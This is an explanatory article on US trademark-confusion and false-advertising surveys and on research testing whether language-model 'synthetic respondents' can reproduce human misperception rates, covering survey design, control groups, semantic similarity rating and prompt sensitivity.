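# Testing language-model consumers against human deception and confusion surveys

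## What deception and confusion surveys measure

Advertising-deception and trademark-confusion surveys estimate how many consumers take a false message from something a company shows them. In a deception survey, the false message is about the product, for example that a sweetener contains sugar or that a guarantee lasts a year. In a confusion survey, it is about origin, and consumers mistakenly think that one company makes, sponsors or has ties to another's goods. Litigants in the United States commission both for trademark and false-advertising suits, and regulators and companies use them too. Whether a language model could take the consumers' place is a newer question, and the answer depends on exactly what consumers do when they respond.

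Deception and confusion surveys show respondents a stimulus, such as an advertisement, a label, a logo or a page of a contract. The misperception rate is the share of respondents who take a false or unsupported message from it. Researchers must choose whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to count the answers, and some of these choices change the rate substantially.

### Whom to ask

A trademark confusion survey should usually question potential buyers of the product accused of causing the confusion. *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (Giri and Herscovici, 2023) illustrates this with a case in which Adidas alleged that consumers would mistake Skechers's Onix shoe for the Adidas Stan Smith. If so, the harm came from people buying the Onix by mistake, and a survey that leaves out Skechers's customers cannot measure it. In cases of reverse confusion, the owner of an older brand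 objects that the public now mistakes its goods for a newcomer's, so the sample has to come from the older brand's customers.

Experts sometimes survey the wrong people. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of a reference manual for judges, describes a survey about digital-evidence software for police departments. Its respondents used photographs in police work but had no say in buying the software. Experts usually guard against this mistake with one or two screening questions. In *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*, Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023) rebuilt several litigated surveys with new human respondents. For a dispute over a snack name, they kept the original expert's screen, which asked whether the person had bought salty snacks in the past three months or expected to in the next three.

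### Wording the question and coding the answer

Whether a message counts as false is partly a legal question. The sweetener Splenda carried the line "Made from Sugar", which was literally true because its manufacture starts with sugar. The court still admitted a survey on whether consumers took the line to mean that Splenda contained sugar or was natural. In another case, an infant formula was advertised as the first choice of doctors. More doctors recommended it than any other formula, but some respondents thought that a majority of doctors did. Giri and Herscovici recount that the court in that case refused to let a survey determine what the words meant.

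Once the expert has specified the false message, they can ask an open question, such as "What was the main point of the commercial?", or offer a list of answers. The choice can change the results a lot. When researchers asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life, 62% picked thinking for themselves from a list of five options, but only 5% came up with it unprompted. The options in a list can also bias the answers. Diamond and colleagues discuss a shampoo commercial that reported tests with more than 900 women. A competitor complained that it implied each woman had compared several brands, when each had tried only one. The competitor's survey asked how many brands each woman tried and offered "one", "two", "three", "four" and "five or more". Of those who answered, 95% said two or more, but four of the five options were in that range.

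Some people agree with whatever a question asserts, which biases yes/no and agree/disagree questions. Across a number of studies, this inflated agreement by about 10%. Offering an explicit "don't know" option commonly raises the proportion who choose it by 20% to 25%. This reduces guessing, but it also lets lazy respondents avoid the effort of answering.

Open answers avoid much of this, but somebody has to code them by reading each answer and assigning it to a category. In academic work, several coders who do not know the purpose of the study follow written instructions, and the researchers report how often the coders agree. Litigation experts often skip these steps for simple measures, arguing that the other side can read the raw answers. In a case between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, Coca-Cola's expert counted 43% of respondents as believing that the advertisement showed Tropicana's juice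 as fresh-squeezed, but the judge read the answers and counted no more than 15%. A misperception rate calculated from a language model's free-text answers can depend on the coding in the same way.

Most confusion surveys also include the follow-up "why do you say that?", and some experts and courts use the replies to decide whether the disputed mark caused the mistake. The trademark lawyer Charles Henn argues in The Trademark Reporter (2023) that the replies are not adequate evidence of causation. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often cannot report what influenced them and give a plausible reason instead. Henn would test for causation by comparing groups.

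### Eveready and Squirt

Most confusion surveys use one of two formats, both named after court cases. The Eveready format comes from a suit by Union Carbide, which made EVEREADY batteries, against an importer of lamps and bulbs labelled Ever-Ready. Union Carbide's expert showed people the importer's lamp and asked who they thought made it, why they thought so, and what else the same company made. Only 0.6% named Union Carbide, but 54.6% said the same company made batteries. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted this as evidence of likely confusion, because buyers can rely on a brand without knowing the name of the company behind it.

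The format became the gold standard, according to Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer who tells its history in The Trademark Reporter, but he thinks the founding survey was flawed. Seeing the word Ever-Ready on the lamp and then being asked about other products could by itself make respondents think of batteries, and the design did not separate that association from a real belief about who made the lamp.

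A modern Eveready survey shows respondents only the newer product. They say which company puts it out, whether that company has a connection with any other, and whether any other company approved or sponsored the product. If they say yes to either of the last two questions, they name the other company. Beebe, Germano and Steckel (2026), in *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?*, put these questions to people who had looked at a web page selling a T-shirt with an old University of Notre Dame logo. They counted as confused anyone who named Notre Dame in any of the three answers. They also accepted "Noter Dame", "the school" and "college team", so stricter coding would have produced a lower confusion rate.

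The Squirt format presents respondents with both products. It comes from a dispute between the maker of SQUIRT, a grapefruit soda, and Seven-Up, which had launched a lemonade drink called QUIRST. In Chicago, interviewers played 152 shoppers radio advertisements for SQUIRT, QUIRST and two other products, then asked whether the same company or different companies put out SQUIRT and QUIRST. Of these shoppers, 34% said the same company. In Phoenix, where shops sold both drinks, interviewers left out the advertisements, and 23% of 476 shoppers gave that answer. Interviewers didn't offer a "don't know" option in either city, but 43% of shoppers in Phoenix and 11% in Chicago volunteered that answer.

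Later experts made the pairing less obvious. In one barbecue-sauce case, respondents first looked at a shelf of ten products, including RAGING BULL sauce. The shelf was then removed, and respondents saw BULL'S-EYE sauce and four other products one at a time. For each, they said whether it came from the same brand or company as something on the shelf. The expert found 26% confusion after subtracting the rate among people whose shelf had held a different sauce, and the court accepted the result as support for likely confusion.

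The Eveready and Squirt formats test different things, so a confusion rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it. An Eveready survey depends on respondents recalling the older brand when they see the newer product, so owners of famous brands prefer it and owners of obscure ones avoid it. A Squirt survey shows respondents both brands and tests whether they link them. This makes sense if shoppers would see the two close together; otherwise, the survey itself suggests the link. In a case between Simon & Schuster and Dove Audio, a Squirt survey put confusion at 36% and an Eveready survey put it at 6.6%; the court gave both only marginal value.

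### The control group and the net rate

Some respondents would give the wrong answer whatever the advertisement contained, because they already held the belief, they guessed, or the question led them to it. To correct for these answers, the expert randomly divides respondents into two groups. The test group sees the disputed stimulus, while the control group sees a version without the disputed element and answers the same questions. Subtracting the control group's misperception rate from the test group's gives the net rate. In an example from Diamond and colleagues, 40% of the test group and 8% of the control group express the false belief, so the advertisement accounts for the difference of 32 percentage points, within the limits of sampling error. In one litigated survey, the rates were 51.9% in the test group and 26.5% in the control group, which left a net rate of 25.4 points, about half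 the test group's rate.

Sampling error deserves a worked case. Suppose 200 people see a disputed label and 200 see a cleaned-up version. In the test group 58 people (29%) take the false message, and in the control group 16 people (8%) do, so the net rate is 21 points. Each group contributes its own error. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and n₁ and n₂ for the two group sizes, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

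= 1.96 × √[ (0.29 × 0.71)/200 + (0.08 × 0.92)/200 ]

≈ 1.96 × 0.0374 ≈ 0.073

or about 7.3 points. The data are compatible with a net rate anywhere from roughly 14 to 28 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many people, 800 per group.

That range matters because courts tend to look for a number inside it. For trademark confusion, Beebe and colleagues put the usual requirement at 20% to 25% of the relevant consumers, with some courts accepting 15%; the later T-shirt article gives a range of 20% to 30%. Swann proposes that a net rate below 10% should suffice from a well-run Eveready survey, but admits he can cite no case law for this. None of these figures is a fixed rule, but an error of five points in either group can move a result from one side of a court's threshold to the other. A simulated survey would have to be at least that accurate to be much use in a close case.

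A survey's result can depend heavily on the choice of control, as the dispute between the bank PNC and the company Plaid shows. Plaid's software connects bank accounts to apps such as Venmo, and PNC complained that the login screens used its branding. PNC's expert recruited people who banked online in states where PNC had branches and had them go through the steps of linking an account. The expert then asked which company provided the login screen and whether that company had a business connection with, or approval from, any other. The test group saw Plaid's screens with the PNC branding. The control group saw a mock-up with only Plaid's branding and a disclaimer that the real screens had lacked. *Court accepts survey with disclaimer control that causes 38% confusion* (Tushnet, 2024) reports that the expert classed 79% of the test group and 38.1% of the control group as confused, and calculated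 a net rate of 41.3% (the small mismatch is presumably due to rounding).

Plaid objected that the disclaimer made the control screen so obviously Plaid's own that it lowered confusion in the control group and raised the net rate. The court admitted the survey anyway, ruling that the objection affected only how much weight the survey deserved. It noted that nearly two fifths of the control group were confused even with the disclaimer. But with the same answers from the test group, a control that confused 10% of people would have produced a net rate of about 69 points, and one that confused 60% would have produced about 19.

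In the second T-shirt experiment, 73% of people who saw no disclaimer were confused, compared with 36% who saw a bold disclaimer, 28% who saw a fine-print one, and 9% when people also had to click a box to confirm that they had read it. Beebe and colleagues were testing disclaimers as a legal remedy, but if an expert had used these three versions as controls for the plain page, the net rate would have been 37, 45 or 64 percentage points, depending on the version.

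The standard advice is to keep the control as close as possible to the disputed stimulus and change only the feature at issue. A survey understates the effect if its control is also confusing, and overstates it if the control differs in too many ways. In a case over the packaging of nutrition bars, the plaintiff claimed a combination of six design features, and its expert used a control that had none of them. The judge agreed with the defence that the resulting 15% figure could not show whether the combination caused the confusion or only one or two of the features did, such as a transparent window that anybody may use. Tushnet, citing the legal scholar Richard Craswell, adds that picking a control means deciding, usually without admitting it, which less confusing alternative would be worth its drawbacks. For example, letting people connect their bank to an app may mean accepting some confusion.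 The net rate measures confusion relative to the chosen alternative, and two honest experts can choose different ones.

### How sure the respondents are

A standard survey counts a guess and a firm belief the same way. To separate them, Beebe and colleagues added a follow-up question asking respondents how likely their answer was to be correct. One test copied an Eveready survey from a dispute over WINEBUD, a proposed name for wine products, which the owner of Budweiser opposed. The original expert had found 24% confusion among 400 people, and the trademark board ruled for the brewer. In the new version, 183 of 1,034 respondents (17.7%) named the brewer or one of its beers. Of those 183, 81 said they were just guessing and another 64 thought their answer only somewhat likely to be correct. The remaining 38, who were more confident, made up 3.7% of the whole sample.

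A Squirt test of two flavoured vodkas, both with lips on the label, showed a similar but smaller effect. Of 102 respondents, 24.5% said that one company made both, a figure that would satisfy many courts. Excluding those who were guessing or only half sure reduced it to 15.7%, which most courts would reject.

Unsure respondents often avoid answering "don't know", which only 8.8% of respondents chose in the vodka test. In a commentary in The Trademark Reporter (2023), the same researchers imagine a new cleanser called AJAR next to the established AJAX. Nobody outside the trade could know who makes AJAR, so "don't know" should be the most common answer, but people dislike admitting ignorance and pick something else.

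These experiments had no control groups, so their rates are raw. The usual method subtracts the control group's rate, but this removes only the guesses that occur equally in both groups. Someone who sees "bud" and guesses Budweiser would be unlikely to make that guess about a control name without "bud" in it, so the guess would remain in the net rate.

Weak beliefs may also make the human surveys unstable. In litigation over the name PRETZEL CRISPS, the expert for the company seeking to register it reported that 55% of respondents thought it was a brand name rather than a common product name. Beebe and colleagues put the same question to 81 people screened the same way and got 27%, although the two surveys gave similar results for most of the comparison names, such as SUN CHIPS and ONION RINGS. They suspect that weak beliefs explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. A simulation that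 matched one survey's result for PRETZEL CRISPS would have been off by 28 percentage points on the other.

### Being misled and judging that others are

All of these surveys put people in a position to make the mistake themselves. A survey can also ask people to judge whether an advertisement is deceptive or whether two names would confuse shoppers. The first survey evidence in an American trademark case, which Coca-Cola introduced against the maker of Chero-Cola about a century ago, included both kinds of task. The psychologist Richard Paynter showed people slips of paper with brand names on them, then had them sort a second set into names they had seen and names they had not. Chero-Cola was only in the second set, and 28% took it for the Coca-Cola they had seen in the first. In a separate experiment, Paynter had people rank ten pairs of names from recent lawsuits by how much confusion each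 would cause among consumers, which measured their opinions about other people's mistakes.

Courts want evidence that respondents were themselves deceived or confused. Swann lists asking respondents whether they believe two marks are likely to cause confusion in the marketplace among the rejected methods. The rejection makes sense because a shopper who spots the catch in the fine print may call an advertisement deceptive because it did not deceive her, while a shopper who fell for it sees nothing wrong. The share of people who are deceived and the share who call the advertisement deceptive can therefore move in opposite directions, and perhaps the same is true of models.

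A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would, for instance as a retired teacher who buys wine. The appeal is mostly cost and speed. The Trademark Reporter puts the plaintiff's survey bill in one 1999 case at $20,600. Diamond and colleagues note that courts may hold a missing survey against a plaintiff who could have paid for one. Plaintiffs who can't afford a survey go without the evidence. A cheap substitute that gave accurate rates of deception and confusion would help small litigants most, and it would let a regulator check far more advertisements than it could by surveying people.

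## How a model is made to answer as a consumer

In a simulated survey, as in a human one, the researcher decides who the respondents are, shows each of them the stimulus, asks the question and turns the replies into data. But many of the choices involved have no counterpart in a human survey, and some of them change the results a great deal.

### From personas to answers

The personas should have the same mix of ages, incomes and so on as the buyers they represent. The easiest way to achieve this is to base each persona on a real person. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an experiment in which the American polling organisation made a "digital twin" for each of several thousand members of its survey panel. Because each twin was based on a panel member, Pew could apply its usual survey weights and compare twins with people group by group. For a confusion survey, the persona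 would also have to include any facts used to screen respondents, such as having bought salty snacks in the past three months.

Even a carefully drawn panel can give the wrong rate. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) distinguish errors in which customers are simulated from errors in how the model answers for them. Suppose a label misleads 40% of older buyers and 20% of younger ones, and half of all buyers are older. The true rate is then 30%. If only one persona in five is older, and the model's rate is 10 points too low for both groups, the simulated survey gives 14%. Reweighting the panel to the correct ages raises this to 20%. Reweighting can't correct the remaining 10-point error because it comes from the model's answers.

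Each persona then gets its own session, so that one answer can't influence the next. In a survey with a control group, this also keeps both versions of a label from appearing in the same session, which would give away the survey's purpose. Putting many questions into one session may be risky too. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol answer all of a persona's questions in one go. Its opinions on unrelated issues were 4.65 times as correlated as people's. Two open models, whose answers the researchers read question by question, had ratios between 1.6 and 3.2, though differences between the models could explain the gap.

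Many current models accept images, so the stimulus can be a picture of the actual advertisement or package. A written description is cheaper to use, but it leaves out typeface, colour and layout, which trademark cases are often about.

The researcher also picks the model, the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each of two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, came within five points of the human result, and the two lists overlap only in part. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the first option in 63% of its responses. Labelling the options with symbols instead of letters reduced this to 54%. A Squirt survey that always offered "the same company" before "different companies"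 could therefore inflate the share of "the same company" answers, so the order should vary from session to session.

Elicitation is how the researcher gets an answer out of the model. The simplest method is to have the model pick one option or give a number. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes another method, in which each persona states a probability for every option (30% for A and 70% for B, say) and the researcher averages these over the panel. The researcher can also read the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its answer, or let it write freely and convert the text into a survey answer afterwards. These methods can give different answers for the same persona. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which the most probable first word often didn't match what the model wrote when it could answer freely.

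### Why asking for a number goes wrong

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Aslak and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 57 surveys in which people rated how likely they were to buy a new personal-care product, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). People mostly answered 4 or 5. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions and the demographics of the same people, and asked for a number. The models mostly answered 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference. Prompting the models to use the top of the scale brought the distribution of their answers slightly closer to people's, but the answers then matched people's preferences between products less well.

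Newer models have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of its synthetic respondents answered that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real adults. The synthetic respondents also tended to avoid the ends of scales. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, 40% of real adults answered "not at all well", compared with 3% of synthetic respondents.

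The likely reason is that the model gives the answer typical of the persona, while real people with that description differ from one another. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from individual participants in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for each profile, but at only 0.28 with the actual participant's answer. Running the same persona again didn't restore the missing variety, as the differences between runs amounted to 12% of the human variation that the profiles left unexplained. Training on human feedback may be part of the cause, since it is known to narrow models' output, but the study could not establish this.

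A model that always gives the typical answer for its persona is a serious problem when measuring misperception. If a label misleads 25% of every kind of buyer, the typical answer for every persona is the correct one, so the measured misperception rate would be zero.

### Semantic similarity rating

Maier and colleagues argue that the problem is asking the model for a number, and they propose semantic similarity rating (SSR) instead. The prompt gives the model a persona and the product, and the model answers "How likely are you to purchase the product?" in a sentence or two. For example, it might answer that it would probably buy the product because it looks easy to use, which could be a 4 or a 5. SSR keeps this ambiguity by turning the answer into probabilities for all five ratings.

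To do this, the researchers wrote a reference statement for each point on the scale, running from a purchase being very unlikely to its being very likely. A second model, an embedding model, converts any text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If v_t is the vector of the answer and v_r the vector of the reference statement for rating r, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

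s_r = (v_r · v_t) / (|v_r| |v_t|)

The probability of rating r is then

p_r = (s_r − s_min) / Σ_k (s_k − s_min)

where s_min is the lowest of the five similarities and the sum runs over all five ratings.

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.46. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, with a mean rating of 3.96. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would be nearly flat, at 15%, 17%, 20%, 25% and 23%, because embeddings of short statements about buying something are all fairly similar, even when the statements are opposites.

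The full formula has two more settings. One gives the lowest-scoring rating a little probability instead of none, and the other sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. The researchers left both at neutral values in the main test. They wrote six sets of reference statements and averaged the results because different sets gave somewhat different distributions. The survey's histogram is the average of the distributions for all personas.

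The conversion itself produces some of the spread in that histogram. Even if every persona wrote the same sentence, SSR would spread the panel's ratings over most of the scale. A realistic-looking histogram is therefore not by itself evidence that the simulated consumers differ from one another as real ones do.

### The Colgate-Palmolive test

The 57 surveys had between 150 and 400 American participants each, 9,300 in all. Every product was a hypothetical concept on a slide, and the surveys belonged to a company, so the results are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Besides SSR and the direct number, Maier and colleagues tried a follow-up rating, in which a fresh session of the same model read the free-text answer and assigned it a number.

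| Elicitation | GPT-4o: ranking | GPT-4o: distribution | Gemini: ranking | Gemini: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct number | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Free text, then follow-up rating | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Free text, then SSR | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

The distribution score compares the human and synthetic histograms for each product. It is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so identical histograms score 1. SSR scored highest for both models. On ranking, Gemini did about as well with the follow-up rating as with SSR.

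The headline claim that SSR reaches 90% of human test–retest reliability comes from the ranking score. To calculate this score, the researchers correlated people's mean rating of each product with the synthetic respondents' mean rating across the 57 products. For GPT-4o with SSR, the correlation was 0.72. A perfect 1 is out of reach because the human means are noisy, so the researchers estimated a ceiling. Nobody answered the same survey twice; instead, the researchers split each survey's participants at random into two halves, 2,000 times, and correlated one half's means with the other's. The 90% is the average correlation between people and model divided by the average correlation between the two halves, not the share of answers that were right.

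A correlation also doesn't measure whether the overall level is right. The average human rating was 4.0. With SSR, GPT-4o averaged 3.8 and Gemini 3.5. When GPT-4o gave numbers directly, it averaged about 3.0 but still scored 82% for ranking. Such errors are tolerable for a company choosing which of several toothpastes to develop. But a method could rank 57 labels perfectly from least to most misleading and still get every rate wrong, which matters to a court that wants to know whether a rate is 12% or 25%.

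Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy that publishes software for SSR, and the other two work for Colgate-Palmolive. The team adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys and says it is unclear how well the same statements would work on others. The models needed no training on the survey answers, but because of this adjustment the 90% is not a clean test on new data. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent* also compares SSR with a conventional machine-learning program that learned from half the surveys and predicted the other half from demographics, product category and price tier. That program scored 65% for ranking and SSR scored 88%, so the language model must have got something from the product descriptions themselves.

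The models also reproduced some differences between groups. Middle-aged people gave higher ratings than younger and older people. GPT-4o reproduced both drops, while Gemini reproduced only the one among younger people. Participants who picked a statement that suggested money problems, from a set describing their finances, were less keen to buy. Both models reproduced this, though GPT-4o overreacted to a statement containing the words "in danger". Similarly, Suchecki and Florès found in their survey data that the persona detail closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. The models reproduced differences by gender and region less well, but those differences were small among people too.

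*Beyond Averages* (2026), which comes from outside the company, tested models against an unpublished 2010 experiment on Korean instant noodles under 12 promotional offers. The models reproduced fairly well which offers people preferred, but not how much people varied in the number of packs they bought, or the few who bought a lot. Asking the models to reason explicitly before answering made the distributions worse.

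### Why false beliefs are harder than purchase intent

Maier and colleagues think their method probably worked because many people explain online why they would or wouldn't buy products like toothpaste. They don't expect it to work for products that people rarely discuss. Unlike a product rating, a question in a deception survey usually has a right answer. The model has to get it wrong about as often as people do, but a capable model may recognize a misleading advertisement that would fool a hurried shopper.

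Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) shows how hard it can be to make a model err as often as people do. The instructions told the model that it was realistic not to know some things or to be wrong, but 98% of the synthetic respondents picked freedom of the press as something the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52% of American adults. The results were closer when the question was whether the Constitution protects the press from private companies, with 33% of people and 30% of synthetic respondents correctly saying no. These questions test knowledge without giving respondents anything to read, so they are only a rough guide to how a model would read a label.

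People also answer "don't know" more readily than models do. On Pew's opinion questions with a "not sure" option, people chose it 16% of the time and synthetic respondents 4%. Many people who name the wrong company in a confusion survey are guessing, so a simulation would have to reproduce guesses as well as beliefs.

### Could it code the answers in a confusion survey?

The first half of SSR suits an Eveready survey, which already asks people to name a company in their own words. But the formula in the second half needs a scale with several points to spread an answer over, and "Who makes this?" has no such scale. With only two reference statements, one for confused and one for not confused, subtracting the lower similarity leaves the other statement with 100%, so SSR assigns each answer to the closer statement.

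Semantic similarity rating (SSR) would probably be a poor coder. Vera Pichardo (2026) points out in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* that texts on the same subject get very similar embeddings even when they express opposite views. A coder has to tell apart answers such as "Notre Dame made this shirt" and "Notre Dame had nothing to do with this shirt". In a test on 69 answers from eight subject areas, SSR assigned the expected rating between 33% and 90% of the time, depending on the area. Reference statements in everyday language did 29 percentage points better than formal ones. Claude and GPT-4o, reading the answers directly, were right 87% and 83% of the time, compared with 65–67% for SSR.

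A language model with a written coding scheme looks more promising than embeddings because it could follow a rule that "the school" counts as naming Notre Dame. Vera Pichardo objects that a model's rating mistakes are less scattered than SSR's and lean in one direction, even when the rater and the writer are models from different companies. As a safeguard, human coders could check a sample of the answers without knowing which came from a model. That would be sensible anyway, given how much the expert and the judge differed in the Coca-Cola and Tropicana case.

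### What a persona adds

Maier and colleagues also ran Gemini without any persona. The histograms were closer to the human ones than they had been with personas, with a distribution score of 0.91, but the ranking score fell from 92% to 50% on the best set of reference statements. Without a persona, the model rated nearly every product favorably. Personas gave it reasons to reject a product, such as a price above the persona's budget.

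Other tests have found much less benefit from personas. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a persona of up to eight attributes taken from a real American participant. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, personas did not clearly improve agreement with people's answers overall, and in many cases made it significantly worse. Agreement changed little on most questions and worsened mainly on a few questions and for groups with few members in the survey.

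Those models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, were small, but better ones don't seem to solve the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 against a simple lookup table giving the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On American attitudes the best models only tied with the table, and on questions about values in 63 countries they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Pew Research Center gave Claude Opus 4.6 extended profiles of its panel members, but *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) still reports an average error of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions.

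In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), a much fuller description of each person improved GPT-4.1's predictions only slightly. The study subtracted the average human answer to each question and measured how much of the remaining variation between people the model could predict. GPT-4.1 predicted 0.10% of it with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with a long record of the person's earlier survey answers. Much of the rest was not random, since about 61% of this variation was stable in a related dataset where people answered the same questions twice. A standard regression on the same survey records, which could also learn from other people's answers to the question, reached 9%.

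Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, probably because the panel's other answers were closer in subject to the questions they held back. Their best synthetic respondents reached a correlation of 0.59 with the real participants on those questions, although the gains shrank as they added information. Ahn and colleagues found that personas helped noticeably on questions about support for policies but hardly at all on the rest. Personas would probably help just as little in predicting whether someone misreads a label, because that depends on attention and on past experience with the brand, which few survey records contain.

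A court needs to know how many buyers are mistaken, not which ones, so a model that predicts individuals poorly could still give an accurate misperception rate. But its poor predictions do mean that longer personas are unlikely to correct an inaccurate rate. Adding randomness is not a good substitute either. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes and invented life stories. The answers became more varied, but on one model the personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people when asked the same thing twice. Some inconsistency would be realistic in a confusion survey because many respondents guess, but there is no reason to think a temperature setting would produce the right number of guesses.

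### Small changes to the prompt

Details of a prompt that no consumer would notice can change a model's answers. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models to choose between a cheap, slow flight and a more expensive, faster one. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheap flight from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered another model's probability from 92% to 59%, and telling that model only that it was a consumer lowered it to about half. Repeating the same question would not reveal these effects, since the probabilities change only when the text does.

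One of Mohammadi's experiments resembles an advertising survey with a control group, with "only" as the disputed word. It compared "costs $200" with "costs only $200" in 1,024 equivalent versions of the question. For one model, "only" made the cheap flight more attractive in 347 versions, less attractive in 429, and had no effect in 248. A researcher who tried a single version could have reported any of these results, and one who tried several could have picked the result that suited a client. Mohammadi tested four open models, and larger commercial ones may be more consistent. But *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) also found that equivalent prompts systematically shift simulated respondents' answers, and it proposes a significance test that accounts for this.

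The practical remedy is to run the test and control groups under many equivalent wordings and treat wording as a separate source of error. Suppose the net rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. Averaging ten randomly chosen wordings still leaves a standard error of about 8/√10, or 2.5 points, no matter how many personas answer each one. With a single wording, the standard error would be 8 points, and the usual margin of error would not include it because it accounts only for variation among respondents.

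## Judging lies and hidden fees

No published study appears to have rerun a litigated trademark-confusion or advertising-deception survey with synthetic respondents. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest simulating a survey before paying for the human one, for example to find out whether a question is ambiguous or leading. All three work for the Brattle Group, a litigation consultancy that runs such surveys, and they don't want courts to treat the simulated answers as evidence. They are running their own study, but it concerns social desirability bias, people's tendency to overstate traits that others admire.

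Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, describes a hypothetical deception survey with models about a juice labelled "made from natural fruit" that contains artificial flavours. Some personas would see only the front label and others the full packaging, including the ingredients, and all would say whether they believed the juice contained only natural ingredients. Arbel offers this as an illustration and reports no results. In a footnote, Arbel mentions asking GPT-4.5 about a bicycle assembled in California around a Chinese frame. The model called a "made in the USA" label on it misleading, but that is a single reply, with no human answers to compare it with.

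Arbel reran three published experiments on how ordinary people judge carelessness, consent and hidden fees. In two of them, a seller has lied to a customer, which makes them the closest available substitutes for a deception survey. They still differ from one because the respondent reads a short story about somebody else, and the story reveals the lie.

### Treating sessions as people

A model can give humanlike answers for the wrong reasons, and Arbel worried about two of them. One is that the model may remember the answer. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have thought a commercial was seriously offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The case appears in eight of 15 textbooks that one scholar sampled, so asking a model about it would mostly test recall. Famous confusion surveys would have the same problem, since court opinions often include the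 percentages.

Showing the model two versions of a story side by side may also reveal what the researcher wants. Arbel therefore gave each story its own session and assigned the versions at random, as in a human experiment.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral Medium and Qwen 3 Max. Each experiment ran once with detailed personas and once without personas. One persona was a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who owned her home, leaned Democrat and had an IQ of 102, and its description included a paragraph about her temperament.

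Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its ratings move in the same direction as theirs when the story changes. The size of the movement and the level of the ratings are secondary.

### A lie about the product and a lie about the points

The consent experiment comes from Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (Yale Law Journal, 2020). A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but falsely says the purchase will earn the points. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 whether the customer consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

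Oddly, people thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet also thought he had consented more fully when the clerk told that lie. The table gives the means that Arbel reports, pooling the answers from all eight models using personas.

| Rating, 1 to 7 | Respondents | Lie about the product | Lie about the points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer consented | People | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
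| Customer consented | Models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |
| Lie mattered to him | People | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| Lie mattered to him | Models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |

(Two of the differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

The models reproduced the pattern, with seven of the eight moving in the same direction as people on each measure. On consent, the exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed practically no difference between the two lies. If every model had an even chance of going either way, seven or more would match people only 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, but they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

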